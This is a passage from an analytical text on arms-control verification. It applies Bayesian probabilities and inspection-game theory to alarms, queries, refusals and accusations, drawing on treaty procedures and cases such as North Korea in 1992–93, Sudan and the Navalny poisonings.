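Under the cost rule, a graver violation lowers p* because missing it does more harm, but it also raises p* because a false accusation does more harm. By demanding stronger evidence for graver charges, the court in effect assumes that the second effect is always larger. That is reasonable for a body that gives binding judgments about past events. A government that suspects a neighbour of building a nuclear weapon has much more to lose by waiting, so the gravity of the charge may justify acting on a lower probability. The base rate may also explain part of the court's demand for stronger evidence. If grave violations are rarer than minor ones, it takes stronger evidence to reach the same probability.

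Arms control bodies sometimes act on less than near-certainty. The IAEA's Board accepted "very likely" as enough in the Syrian case. The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar also used a lower standard than the ICJ, "reasonable grounds to believe". The court was therefore somewhat cautious about the mission's findings, though it accepted that the mission's methods were rigorous. Such a standard suits a body whose findings can prompt further investigation, much as a query needs less certainty than an accusation.

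## Following up an alarm with a query

At a prior of 0.1%, the running alarm is 8.7% likely to be true, which on the example costs calls for a query. Suppose the query is an inspection that finds evidence in 80% of cases where there is a violation and wrongly finds it in 2% of cases where there isn't. In the original count of 10,000 cases the alarm sounded 109.4 times, and inspecting every one of those cases would on average give these results:

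| | Inspection positive | Inspection negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 7.6 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Compliance | 2.0 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| Total | 9.6 | 99.8 | 109.4 |

After a positive inspection, the probability of a violation is 7.6 out of 9.6, or 79%. After a negative one, it is 1.9 out of 99.8, or 1.9%. A positive result multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.8/0.02 = 40, and a negative result divides them by about five. Either result settles what to do, because both probabilities fall outside the 3.5% to 63% range in which a query was the best response.

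Officials should expect about nine inspections in ten to find nothing. After a negative inspection, the estimated probability that the state is cheating is 1.9%, still 19 times what it was before the alarm. The alarm multiplied the odds of cheating by 95, and a negative inspection divides them by only about five, because inspections miss one violation in five.

### Follow-ups that repeat the first error

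As with a pair of sensors, these figures hold only if the inspection doesn't share the alarm's cause of error. The 2% has to be the rate of false confirmation among compliant states that have already set off the alarm, not among compliant states in general.

Suppose the alarm came from the chemical analysis of a soil sample, and laboratory contamination of the sample causes half of all such false alarms. A follow-up test of the same sample would find the contamination every time. It would therefore confirm 51% of false alarms (all of the contaminated half, plus 2% of the rest), and a positive result would raise the probability of a violation from 8.7% to only 13%. Testing a fresh sample from the site would avoid this problem.

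Repeated confirmation can be a warning sign. Ellis (2016), in *Overwhelming evidence*, describes a mathematical study led by the University of Adelaide of a hypothetical case in which 13 witnesses all confidently identify a suspect they saw only briefly. Three matching identifications make guilt likely, but each further one lowers confidence. People who glimpse a stranger rarely all agree, so unanimity suggests a flaw in how the police collected the identifications. Unanimity would not be surprising if the suspect had held the witnesses hostage for a month.

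The same thing can happen with inspections. Suppose that in 1% of false alarms, whatever caused the alarm also makes every follow-up positive. One positive follow-up then raises the probability of a violation in the running example to 72%, and a second raises it to 85%. A third lowers it to 83%, and ten in a row lower it to 51%. A follow-up should miss a real violation one time in five, so a long unbroken run of positives makes a shared fault more likely.

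### The steps that treaties provide

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state with doubts about another write to it directly. The recipient has ten days to send information that answers the doubt and to explain how it does so. The state can also send its question through the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. The Council must pass the question on within 24 hours, and the recipient again has ten days to reply. If the answer is inadequate, the state can ask for more information, and the Council can have experts examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state can ask for a special session of all the parties.

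Any party can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, has shorter deadlines for answers but makes inspections harder to get. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a state has 48 hours to answer a request for clarification. An on-site inspection needs at least 30 votes from a council of 51, which has 96 hours to decide. During that time, the head of the treaty organisation must ask the suspected state for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. If the council approves the inspection, inspectors arrive within six days of the original request.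 The inspection then continues beyond its first report unless a majority of the council votes to end it.

So an undecided member who abstains helps an inspection go ahead in the chemical weapons council but helps block it in the test-ban council. Under the test-ban rule, 22 members could prevent an inspection by abstaining to avoid giving offense.

The IAEA usually begins by asking the state questions. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also ask for complementary access, normally at 24 hours' notice, to check that a site holds no undeclared material or to clear up an inconsistency. A special inspection can reach places that ordinary inspections don't cover. North Korea's safeguards agreement, as quoted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), allows one if the agency considers the state's information inadequate. The agency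 must first consult the state and get its agreement for access to additional places. If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay.

| Step | Time limit | Vote | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: clarification | Answer within 10 days | None | Occasional |
| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | At least 12 hours' notice | Three quarters of the Council can stop it | No requests from 1997 to July 2025 |
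| Nuclear tests: clarification | Answer within 48 hours | None | Treaty not in force |
| Nuclear tests: on-site inspection | Decision within 96 hours, arrival within six days | 30 votes needed to start it | Treaty not in force |
| IAEA: complementary access | Usually 24 hours' notice | None | Regular |
| IAEA: special inspection | None | Board decision if the state disagrees | Rare |

The strongest inspection powers are the least used. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no party had ever requested a challenge inspection or the treaty's formal investigation of alleged use. States have instead asked for improvised missions in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and the United Kingdom. IAEA special inspections have been almost as rare. Romania requested one in 1992, after its new government disclosed the previous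 government's experiment. North Korea refused the best-known later request.

Requests for clarification are more common, but recent ones have settled little. OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) records that Mauritania, Chad and Benin asked the Council in June 2025 to obtain clarification from Sudan about alleged chemical weapons use. The Council's chairperson forwarded the requests on 17 June, and members had Sudan's answer by 23 June. More than a year later, the OPCW said the process was still going on, according to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026).

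A request to Russia has followed a similar course. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reports that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom say the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died of poisoning with epibatidine, a frog toxin. Their formal request for clarification, dated 5 March 2026, appears in OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). The OPCW circulated a Russian reply dated 13 March (OPCW, 2026), and France wrote again on 4 May, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In both cases the answer came within the ten days, but the treaty can only set a deadline for an answer and cannot ensure that the answer is good.

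### What an answer, a delay or a refusal is worth

A state's response to a query is evidence too, with a likelihood ratio of its own.

A bare denial barely changes the probability that a state is cheating, because nearly all states would deny it, whether or not they are complying. If 99% of compliant states and 97% of violators would deny the charge, a denial lowers the probability from 8.7% to 8.5%. An answer that outsiders can check is more informative. If 70% of compliant states but only 20% of violators could produce records that survive checking, the probability falls to 2.6% for a state that produces them and rises to 20% for one that doesn't.

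By this measure, Sudan's defence has been weak. It rests mainly on an interim report, described in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026), by a national committee that Sudan set up after the United States accused it in 2025. The committee found no evidence of chemical weapons use at the locations it examined. A guilty government would probably have published the same conclusion, and the American ambassador replied that a domestic inquiry was no substitute for independent verification. Sudan also says that it invited American experts to investigate on the ground and that the United States never responded. Such an invitation is better evidence than the committee's report, since violators should be more reluctant to make it. However, a host who chooses the visitors, places and dates takes less risk than one who accepts a challenge inspection.

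Governments often disagree about whether a reply answers the question. In October 2021, 45 states sent Russia four questions about the 2020 poisoning of Navalny. The United Kingdom (2021) complained that the reply "made no attempt to answer the four questions". Russia had meanwhile asked France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom its own questions. They answered on time, and Russia (2021) called their replies "bereft of substance". An outsider has to read such replies to judge them, because the complaints would sound the same whoever was right.

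Delay is usually weaker evidence of a violation than a bad answer because it has so many innocent causes. If 60% of violators and 40% of compliant states would miss a deadline, missing it raises the probability of a violation from 8.7% to only 12.5%. Some states would delay inspectors without meaning to. The OPCW reports that by the end of May 2025, 49 of the 193 parties had not arranged the two-year visas that inspectors are supposed to have, 51 had not named a point of entry, and 107 had provided no record of which radio frequencies a team could use. A week lost over a visa is weak evidence against a state that has never had its paperwork in order, but rather stronger evidence against one that had everything ready and then withdrew it.

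Compliant states also refuse access, to protect military and commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty, so a refusal is weaker evidence of a violation than it looks. Suppose violators refuse 90% of the time and compliant states refuse 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 8.7% to only 22%. Of the 109.4 alarms, about 39 lead to a refusal, and about 30 of those refusals come from compliant states.

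With the example costs, the 22% probability of a violation after a refusal is too low to justify an accusation even if the government has no further queries to try, because the threshold in that case is 28.6%. Consent is stronger evidence than refusal. Only 10% of violators agree to an inspection, compared with 70% of compliant states, so consent lowers the probability of a violation to 1.3% before inspectors find anything. This assumes violators don't learn to agree and then hide the evidence.

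A refusal may itself be a violation, even if the state is hiding nothing. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have promised to admit challenge inspectors, so a party that turned them away would certainly have broken that promise, even if the probability that it had chemical weapons was only 22%. A government can accuse the party of refusing inspection, which is provable, without claiming that it has chemical weapons. The IAEA's Board took this approach in 1993.

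### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May it gave the IAEA its initial report, a list of its nuclear material and installations. The list included a nearly finished plant at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had extracted plutonium there only once, in 1990, when it recovered a small quantity from damaged fuel rods.

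Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process. The samples should have matched, but from July the analyses showed that they didn't. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to a pair of odd gloves in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared and waste it hadn't shown, and the analyses suggested several rounds of extraction instead of one. The analyses couldn't show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, and only kilograms would have been enough for a bomb.

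The agency first asked for explanations. Blix told the Security Council that mistakes in such reports are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up, as happened with some of the smaller discrepancies in North Korea. The agency also looked for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

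In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials pay short visits to two sites. One was unrelated to nuclear work, and the agency dropped it. The other appeared to be a one-storey building with some military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during its construction, which the agency obtained later, showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Pictures from that autumn showed another site at Nyongbyon being covered with earth. It had the layout of a nuclear waste store and closely resembled one that inspectors knew near Baghdad. The road to it was gone, and there were new trees and shrubs.

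At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, Blix asked to see the building again and to take samples at both places. He presented this as taking up an earlier invitation, because the agency thought an informal visit would be less dramatic than a special inspection and easier for North Korea to accept. The agency had never used a special inspection against an undeclared site. The North Korean minister didn't refuse, but no invitation followed. A mission to Pyongyang in January 1993 made no more progress, and neither did an inspection team that spent nearly two weeks in discussions. North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the agency was relying on third-party information.

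On 9 February Blix formally requested a special inspection. The minister travelled to Vienna with a team of experts but offered no access. The Board saw the satellite pictures in a closed session, and on 25 February it called on North Korea to admit the inspectors and told Blix to report back within a month. On 10 March North Korea replied that it could not consider receiving a team during a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, 51 days after the formal request, and reported the matter to the Security Council.

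The Board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement by denying access, and that the agency therefore could not verify that no plutonium had been diverted to weapons. It did not find that diversion had taken place.

The refusal alone would have been weak evidence of a hidden weapons programme. North Korea was secretive, its relations with the United States were hostile, and it might well have barred foreigners from a military building that held nothing nuclear. But the agency also had the samples and the photographs, and a mistake in analysing the samples would not have caused a mistake in reading the photographs. Military secrecy also explains the refusal better than it explains why North Korea would bury something shaped like a waste store.

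The effect of a refusal depends on the other evidence, as an example with invented likelihood ratios shows. Suppose the mismatched samples were the alarm from the running example, which put the probability of a violation at 8.7%, and the satellite pictures had a likelihood ratio of 10. Together they would put the probability at 49%. A refusal that would have raised 8.7% to 22% would then raise 49% to 74%. A refusal raises the probability most when the other evidence leaves a violation about as likely as not.

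The anti-nuclear group WISE reports that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. This did little to help the inspectors. According to an IAEA report to its member states, no inspections had taken place since September 1993, and in December Blix had to tell the Board that safeguards in North Korea had deteriorated further.

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the fuel from its reactor. The agency could have analysed selected rods to reconstruct the reactor's history and work out how much plutonium it had produced. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that this opportunity would be gone "within days". In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which froze the reactor and the extraction plant but postponed for years the accounting of plutonium already produced.

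### What queries cost

The North Korean case involved most of the drawbacks a query can have, including delay. At least eight months passed between the first discrepancy and the Board's finding, during which the suspected waste store was covered with earth and trees.

A violator that uses the delay to clean up also makes the next inspection less informative. If cleaning up halves the chance of finding evidence, from 80% to 40%, an inspection that finds nothing leaves the probability of a violation at 5.5% instead of 1.9%. That is still high enough to justify another query, so the inspection does not bring the government closer to a decision.

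How much evidence a violator can remove depends on what it is hiding. Waste from plutonium extraction is bulky, but chlorine disperses, and a former British intelligence officer told The National that it would do so quickly in Sudan's heat. A former OPCW investigator said that to establish that an attack had happened, inspectors would have to interview people who were there about what they "felt, smelt and saw". An inquiry that depends on witnesses can start later than one that depends on traces of gas, but it will probably be wrong more often.

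Even a challenge inspection gives some warning. The suspected state is notified at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country, and the procedure reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists allows up to 24 more hours to settle the site's perimeter, even if the state accepts the requested perimeter. A letter with a ten-day deadline gives far more warning. Under both the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties, states should try clarification first "whenever possible", but they may go straight to an inspection request, which is the better choice if the evidence is likely to disappear.

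Inspected states worry about exposing secrets. The chemical weapons treaty lets them shield sensitive installations unrelated to the suspicion, but a state that offers less than full access must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in some other way. Blix similarly offered to discuss with North Korea arrangements that would limit what inspectors could learn at the military sites. Inspectors learn less under such arrangements, but compliant states have less reason to refuse. If compliant states' refusal rate fell from 30% to 5% as a result, a refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 8.7% to 63%, instead of to 22%.

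The state making the query also has secrets to protect. The state receiving it will want to know what prompted the question. According to the Sudan Tribune, Sudan's delegation to the OPCW argued that handling an allegation objectively requires access to the information behind it. This is reasonable, because a compliant state can hardly explain a photograph it hasn't seen. But showing the photograph may reveal its source, as it would in a public accusation. In the 1970s the Soviet Union learned through espionage how much American satellites could pick up from its missile tests. It then began to encrypt the signals, which SIPRI thinks was partly because of this discovery.

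A government may also want to keep quiet about a method that the other side already knows about. American officials did not publicly admit to photographing the Soviet Union from satellites until 1978. SIPRI suggests that this silence made it easier for the Soviet Union to tolerate the practice, though by 1985 SIPRI thought the secrecy was no longer useful and was damaging public confidence in arms control.

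Queries based on one country's intelligence also raise a question of fairness, because only a few states have the satellites. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, some states argued during the test-ban negotiations that such intelligence should not be grounds for an inspection, since the countries with more of it would use it in a discriminatory way. The treaty nevertheless allows inspection requests based on national intelligence, the treaty's own monitoring network, or both.

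States can also use queries to harass each other. Under the chemical weapons treaty, states must avoid unfounded requests, and the treaty's Council may consider charging an abuser for the inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, a state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may also lose its right to request inspections, or its right to a council seat, for a time. These penalties discourage nuisance requests, but they could also deter an honest government whose alarm is 8.7% likely to be true. Its inspection would probably find nothing, and it would then have to persuade the council that the request had been reasonable. The test-ban council should judge a request by the evidence available when the state made it.

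### Routine queries and queries that accuse

A query causes less offence if every alarm triggers one automatically, because the recipient learns only that an alarm has sounded. When a government chooses which alarms to ask about, the recipient and everyone else can reasonably infer that the government suspects the recipient. The challenge inspection is an extreme case. After decades without one, the first request would look like a declaration that the target was guilty, and that impression grows stronger with every further year without a request.

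Governments that have a choice often try to make a query sound less like an accusation. Blix, for example, tried to treat his visit as a response to an old invitation. The states that questioned Russia in 2021 asked about a possible failure to enforce its own laws against chemical weapons rather than about a state assassination attempt. Meier and Kelle (2021) called this the least confrontational approach possible under the circumstances, though Russia's counter-questions suggest that Moscow didn't see it that way. The United States did the opposite with Sudan by announcing its conclusion first. Sudan (2025) objected that the United States had skipped the essential first step of notifying the OPCW. That complaint doesn't make the allegation less likely to be true, but it allowed Sudan to talk about procedure instead of the evidence.

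Making queries routine could remove the political offence they cause. If that cut the cost of a query from 2 to 0.5, with the other example costs unchanged, querying would be worthwhile from a probability of 1.6% upwards instead of 3.5%. Compliant states would also have less reason to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of cheating. Complementary access comes closest to a routine query. Inspectors ask for it in many countries where they suspect nothing, so a request doesn't single out any state.

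Unlike discretionary queries, automatic ones show a violator exactly which of its activities the sensors can detect, because a query follows every alarm. The violator can then experiment until the queries stop. The monitoring body could counter this by also sending some queries at random, without an alarm, so that no recipient could be sure why it had received one. That would mean more work and more queries for compliant states, which already receive about 100 of every 109 in the running example.

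The less a step costs, the stronger the case for making it automatic. A letter asking for an explanation costs little and can go out after every alarm. An inspection of a military site costs much more, and few states would agree in advance to admit inspectors each time a system with a 1% false alarm probability raised an alarm. The test-ban treaty combines a discretionary step with an automatic one. A state decides for itself whether to request an inspection, but once it does, the head of the organisation must ask the suspected state for an explanation and pass any answer on to the council before it votes.

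## Allowing for a state that anticipates the response

The calculations so far treat the prior as a fixed number, like the share of a population that has a disease. But a state decides whether to cheat, and it can take into account how good the monitoring is and how other governments respond to alarms. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, describe guilt and innocence in this setting as "strategic choices" rather than "states of nature". If the monitoring or the response changes, the rate of cheating may change, and a prior based on older records will then be wrong.

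O'Neill calls analysis that ignores this reaction "myopic thinking". Analysts usually include the reaction by using an inspection game, a mathematical model in which one party chooses whether to violate and the other chooses how to inspect or respond, each anticipating the other. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the arms control problems of the 1960s and describes its later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental protection.

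### The equilibrium violation rate

Suppose a government can only accuse or stay silent, and it has the same alarm as before (h = 0.95, f = 0.01). With the earlier example costs of 40 for a false accusation and 100 for a missed violation, its accusation threshold p* is 28.6%.

Suppose the government accused the state of cheating after every alarm. A state that feared accusation enough would never cheat, so every alarm would be false and the government would do better to ignore them all. But if the government ignored them all, the state could cheat freely, most alarms would be true, and the government would do better to accuse. The stable outcome is for the state to cheat occasionally and the government to accuse after some alarms but not others. Game theorists call this a mixed-strategy equilibrium, because each side randomises and neither could gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

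A government that sometimes accuses and sometimes doesn't, on the same evidence, must expect the same loss from both. That happens only when the probability of a violation is exactly p*. So in equilibrium the PPV equals p*, however good the sensor is, and the violation rate has to adjust to make this true. Setting the odds after an alarm equal to the threshold odds and solving for the prior odds gives

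odds of violation = [p*/(1 − p*)] × f/h

In the running example, the violation rate is 0.4 × 0.01/0.95 = 0.0042, or 0.42%. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same formula in different notation for a state and a verification authority. The next table applies the formula to four sensors.

| Detection probability | False alarm probability | Violations in 10,000 cases | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
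|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 79 | 40 | 99 | 28.6% |
| 95% | 1% | 42 | 40 | 100 | 28.6% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 4.2 | 4.0 | 10 | 28.6% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 28.6% |

Reducing the false alarm probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the violation rate from 0.42% to 0.042% and leaves the PPV unchanged. An official who kept the old prior of 0.42% would calculate a PPV of 80% for the improved sensor and accuse far too readily. The improvement still reduces the government's total loss from about 4,190 to about 420 per 10,000 cases. This total equals the loss from ignoring every alarm, because the government loses the same whether or not it accuses.

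### How often the government must accuse

The state has to be undecided too, or it would always cheat or always comply. Let g be its gain from a violation that brings no accusation, b its loss if the government accuses it of a violation it did commit, and c its loss from a false accusation, all measured against complying in peace. Let s be the probability that the government accuses after an alarm. A violator faces an accusation with probability hs and a compliant state with probability fs, so cheating and complying are equally attractive when

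(1 − hs)g − hsb = −fsc

Solving for s gives

s = g / (h(g + b) − fc)

If g is 10, b is 40 and c is 20, the government accuses after 21% of alarms. With the better sensor, at f = 0.1%, the figure is almost the same.

This equilibrium exists only if s is at most 1, which requires hb − fc to be at least (1 − h)g. In other words, accusing the state after every alarm must be enough to deter it from cheating. The alarm in the running example easily meets this condition, because with the same losses the state's gain would have to exceed 756 to violate it. An alarm that caught only 20% of violations would not meet it, because accusing after every alarm would deter only states with gains below 9.75, and this state could gain 10.

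With this weak alarm, the government accuses after every alarm and also about 1% of the time after silence. It is now indifferent between accusing and not accusing after silence, so the probability of a violation after silence must equal p*. The odds of violation become [p*/(1 − p*)] × (1 − f)/(1 − h), which gives a violation rate of 33% and a PPV of 91%. Replacing the weak alarm with the one in the running example cuts violations from 33% to 0.42% but also lowers the chance that an alarm is true from 91% to 28.6%, so a government that judged its sensors by how often their alarms were true would prefer the weak one.

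The formula for the violation rate contains the government's losses but not the state's. If the state's loss from a deserved accusation rises from 40 to 90, the government needs to accuse only half as often, and the state cheats as much as before. If the government's loss from a missed violation rises from 100 to 1,000, the violation rate falls to 0.042%, because the government will accuse on weaker evidence. If its loss from a false accusation rises from 40 to 200, the violation rate rises to 2.1%.

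The claim that penalties don't matter depends on evidence coming in only two grades, alarm and silence. O'Neill also analysed tests with continuous grades of evidence, where heavier penalties do make violations rarer, and the observer responds by demanding more evidence before accusing. In these tests, p* is the probability of guilt only for a signal that barely justifies an accusation. Stronger signals are more likely to be true, so the average PPV is above p*.

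### O'Neill's better but more ambiguous test

In 1981 Eugene Rostow, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, promised verification provisions that would limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations. O'Neill built his model to show that this was the wrong aim. An "observer" watches an "inspectee", and the game runs as follows:

1. The inspectee learns how much it would gain from successful cheating, a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The observer knows this range but not the number.
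2. The inspectee cheats or complies.
3. An indicator reads "guilty" or "innocent", with some chance of error.
4. The observer accuses or doesn't.

The observer gets 1 if the inspectee complies and is not accused, 0 if it accuses the inspectee, rightly or wrongly, and −1 if it misses a violation. A false accusation and a missed violation each leave the observer one point worse off than the correct decision would, so p* is 50%. The inspectee gets 0 if it complies, −1 if it cheats and is accused, and its private gain if it cheats and is not accused. O'Neill solved the game for two indicators, the second of which is better in both respects.

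| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" if there is a violation | 30% | 76% |
| "Guilty" if there is no violation | 20% | 10% |
| "Innocent" if there is a violation | 70% | 24% |
| "Innocent" if there is no violation | 80% | 90% |
| Accusation after "guilty" | Always | 62% of the time |
| Accusation after "innocent" | 2.6% of the time | Never |
| Probability of violation beforehand | 53% | 12% |
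| Probability of violation after "guilty" | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of violation after "innocent" | 50% | 3% |
| Observer's expected benefit | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The better indicator reduces cheating from 53% to 12%, yet a "guilty" reading now leaves the observer completely unsure whether there was a violation. The observer has more reason to trust the reading, but in this case it has even more reason to doubt that the inspectee would dare to cheat under such good monitoring. The observer is also more ambivalent than before about how to respond, since accusing and staying silent now have the same expected value.

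O'Neill's last row doesn't follow from the payoffs he lists, which imply expected benefits of about 0 and 0.77. The corrected figures strengthen his case, because they show that with the original indicator the observer does no better than if it accused everyone without looking.

The fall from 63% to 50% comes from the same switch as in the weak alarm example. The original indicator is so poor that the observer accuses after every "guilty" reading and is undecided after an "innocent" one, so the 50% threshold appears in the "innocent" row. With the improved indicator, the observer is undecided after a "guilty" reading, and the threshold moves to that row. Further improvement would reduce cheating but leave the PPV at 50%. For example, if the indicator's false alarm probability fell from 10% to 1%, cheating would fall from 12% to 1.3%.

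In this model, inspected parties with a strong motive cheat and the others comply, so none of them has to choose at random. The cheating looks random only because the observer can't see the motive. This answers part of the objection that governments don't randomise over their national security.

A better test can even increase cheating. O'Neill's second example uses different payoffs, and the two indicators have nearly the same detection probability.

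| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" if there is a violation | 44% | 46% |
| "Guilty" if there is no violation | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of violation beforehand | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Accusation if there is a violation | 46.7% | 46.2% |
| Accusation if there is no violation | 23.8% | 10.3% |
| Observer's expected benefit | 0.133 | 0.154 |
| Inspectee's expected benefit | 0.067 | 0.077 |

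The observer accuses after every "guilty" reading with either indicator, and the figures imply a p* of about 9%. The improved indicator makes an "innocent" reading more reassuring, so the observer almost stops accusing after that reading, and a violator becomes slightly safer. Both sides still prefer the improved indicator because false accusations fall by more than half.

O'Neill calls a test "sluggish" if it rarely reads "guilty" but is highly credible when it does. His example is a treaty that lets inspectors drill for radioactivity whenever a seismic network flags a suspected nuclear test. The drilling nearly eliminates false alarms but still misses some explosions. Such a test suits a cautious observer, and an inspectee who knows this may take a few more risks. A lower false alarm probability therefore may not help a government whose main aim is to reduce cheating.

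### Committing to a response in advance

In equilibrium, the state still cheats sometimes because the government decides how to respond after it sees the alarm. The government could do better by committing to a response beforehand. In the running example, if it commits to accuse after slightly more than 21% of alarms, the state does better by complying and never cheats. In 10,000 cases, all 100 alarms are then false and 21 lead to accusations against an innocent state, but the government's loss is about 850, compared with 4,190 without the commitment.

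The idea goes back to the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Several game theorists studied how best to use a small quota. One of them, Michael Maschler, showed in 1966 that an inspector gains by announcing its strategy and sticking to it, which is now called inspector leadership. In Avenhaus's version, the inspector announces a false alarm probability, which determines how much evidence will trigger an alarm. The best choice is the lowest false alarm probability that still deters cheating. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend the result to inspections over many periods and remark that various international safeguards systems already use the principle of announcing the procedure.

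Commitment deters less well if inspections can run out. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) studies an inspector with fewer inspections than time periods, facing a state that may violate several times, for example by stealing enough nuclear material for a bomb in stages. If the inspector commits to its random schedule, the state acts legally while inspections remain. The smallest case has one inspection, two periods and one intended violation. Suppose the state gains 1 from success and loses 1 if caught, while the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one. The inspector should then use its inspection in the first period with probability one third. The probability that the state violates at some point is 78% without commitment and 33% with it. Under commitment, the state waits and cheats only if the inspector has already used its inspection.

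O'Neill objects that such commitments aren't credible. They require the government to accuse the state even when it doesn't believe the state cheated and expects to gain more by preserving the treaty. A sensible government would back out, and the state can foresee this, so it isn't deterred. O'Neill therefore thinks it safer to leave commitment out of a model unless the modeler can point to a real mechanism that forces the government to keep its word.

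One candidate is to commit to queries instead of accusations. Take the earlier query, which costs 2, confirms 80% of real violations and wrongly confirms 2% of innocent cases, and assume that it costs the state nothing. To deter the state, the government must then query after about 26% of alarms and accuse whenever the query confirms a violation. The results per 10,000 cases are:

| Response to alarms | Violations | Government's loss |
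|---|---|---|
| Accusation, decided after the alarm | 42 | 4,190 |
| Accusation, committed in advance | 0 | 850 |
| Query, decided after the alarm | 3.8 | 380 |
| Query, committed in advance | 0 | 74 |

A low-stakes query reduces cheating elevenfold even without commitment, because the government is willing to send one at a PPV of 3.5%. That gain is bigger than the gain from committing to accusations. A commitment to send queries is also more credible than a commitment to accuse. A government that is sure of the state's innocence expects to lose 2.8 by sending a query, compared with 40 by making an accusation, so it has much less reason to back out. A treaty that makes inspections automatic would remove the choice. Some of the credibility problem remains, because about once in 19,000 cases a query will wrongly confirm a violation, and the government will have to accuse a state that it has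 every reason to think innocent.

Delegation is another possible mechanism. An independent agency with a fixed mandate doesn't bear the political consequences of a false alarm, so it has less reason to back out. Kirstein (2009), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, cites earlier work on tax audits in which a government benefits from handing the auditing to a separate authority for this reason. The IAEA's inspectors fit this description fairly well, but its Board does not, because it is made up of governments.

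An inspector may also keep inspecting because it wants the data. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models an inspector that can learn only by inspecting whether the current risk is high or low, as the risk switches unpredictably between the two. An inspector that considers only the present stops inspecting when a target seems safe, so it doesn't notice when the risk returns. In the long run it does no better than one that ignores its data. An inspector that values information inspects more often than the immediate risk justifies. Potential violators know this, so they cheat less, even though the inspector hasn't committed to inspecting. In this model, raising the penalty reduces cheating only if the inspector values information.

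The benefit disappears if potential violators can see the same detection records as the inspector. They can then work out how suspicious the inspector is at each moment and adjust their behavior. All the inspection policies that Che and colleagues compare then lead to the same loss. This is a drawback for treaties, because openness about past findings helps other governments judge whether an accusation is fair.

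### When the government accuses too readily

Kirstein's model replaces the arms inspector with an anti-doping enforcer who has a free but imperfect test and wants to punish the guilty and spare the innocent. He first applied the model to judges, in *Bayesian Monitoring* (Kirstein, 2005). The enforcer uses Bayes' theorem to combine the test result with how the athlete is likely to have behaved. The model has three equilibria, which the table shows for the alarm in the running example and its costs.

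| Equilibrium | Accusation after silence | Accusation after an alarm | Violation rate | Violation rate if h rises to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Never | Sometimes | 0.42% | 0.40% |
| Draconian | Sometimes | Always | 89% | 98% |
| Tyrannic | Always | Always | 100% | 100% |

The lenient equilibrium is the one derived above. In the tyrannic one, the athlete always dopes because punishment will follow anyway, and the enforcer always punishes because the athlete always dopes. In the draconian equilibrium, a better test leads to more doping. None of the three produces complete compliance as long as the test makes both kinds of error. In the journal version, *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Enforcement* (Kirstein, 2014), Kirstein concluded that the legal framework should rule out the two harsher equilibria.

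The harsher equilibria exist in his model because an athlete who is punished keeps the benefit of doping, so an athlete who expects punishment either way may as well dope. In the treaty example, a state loses 40 from a deserved accusation and 20 from a false one, so a state that expected an accusation whatever it did would still prefer to comply, and only the lenient equilibrium remains. The harsher equilibria would return if an innocent state suffered as much as a guilty one and the guilty one kept its weapons.

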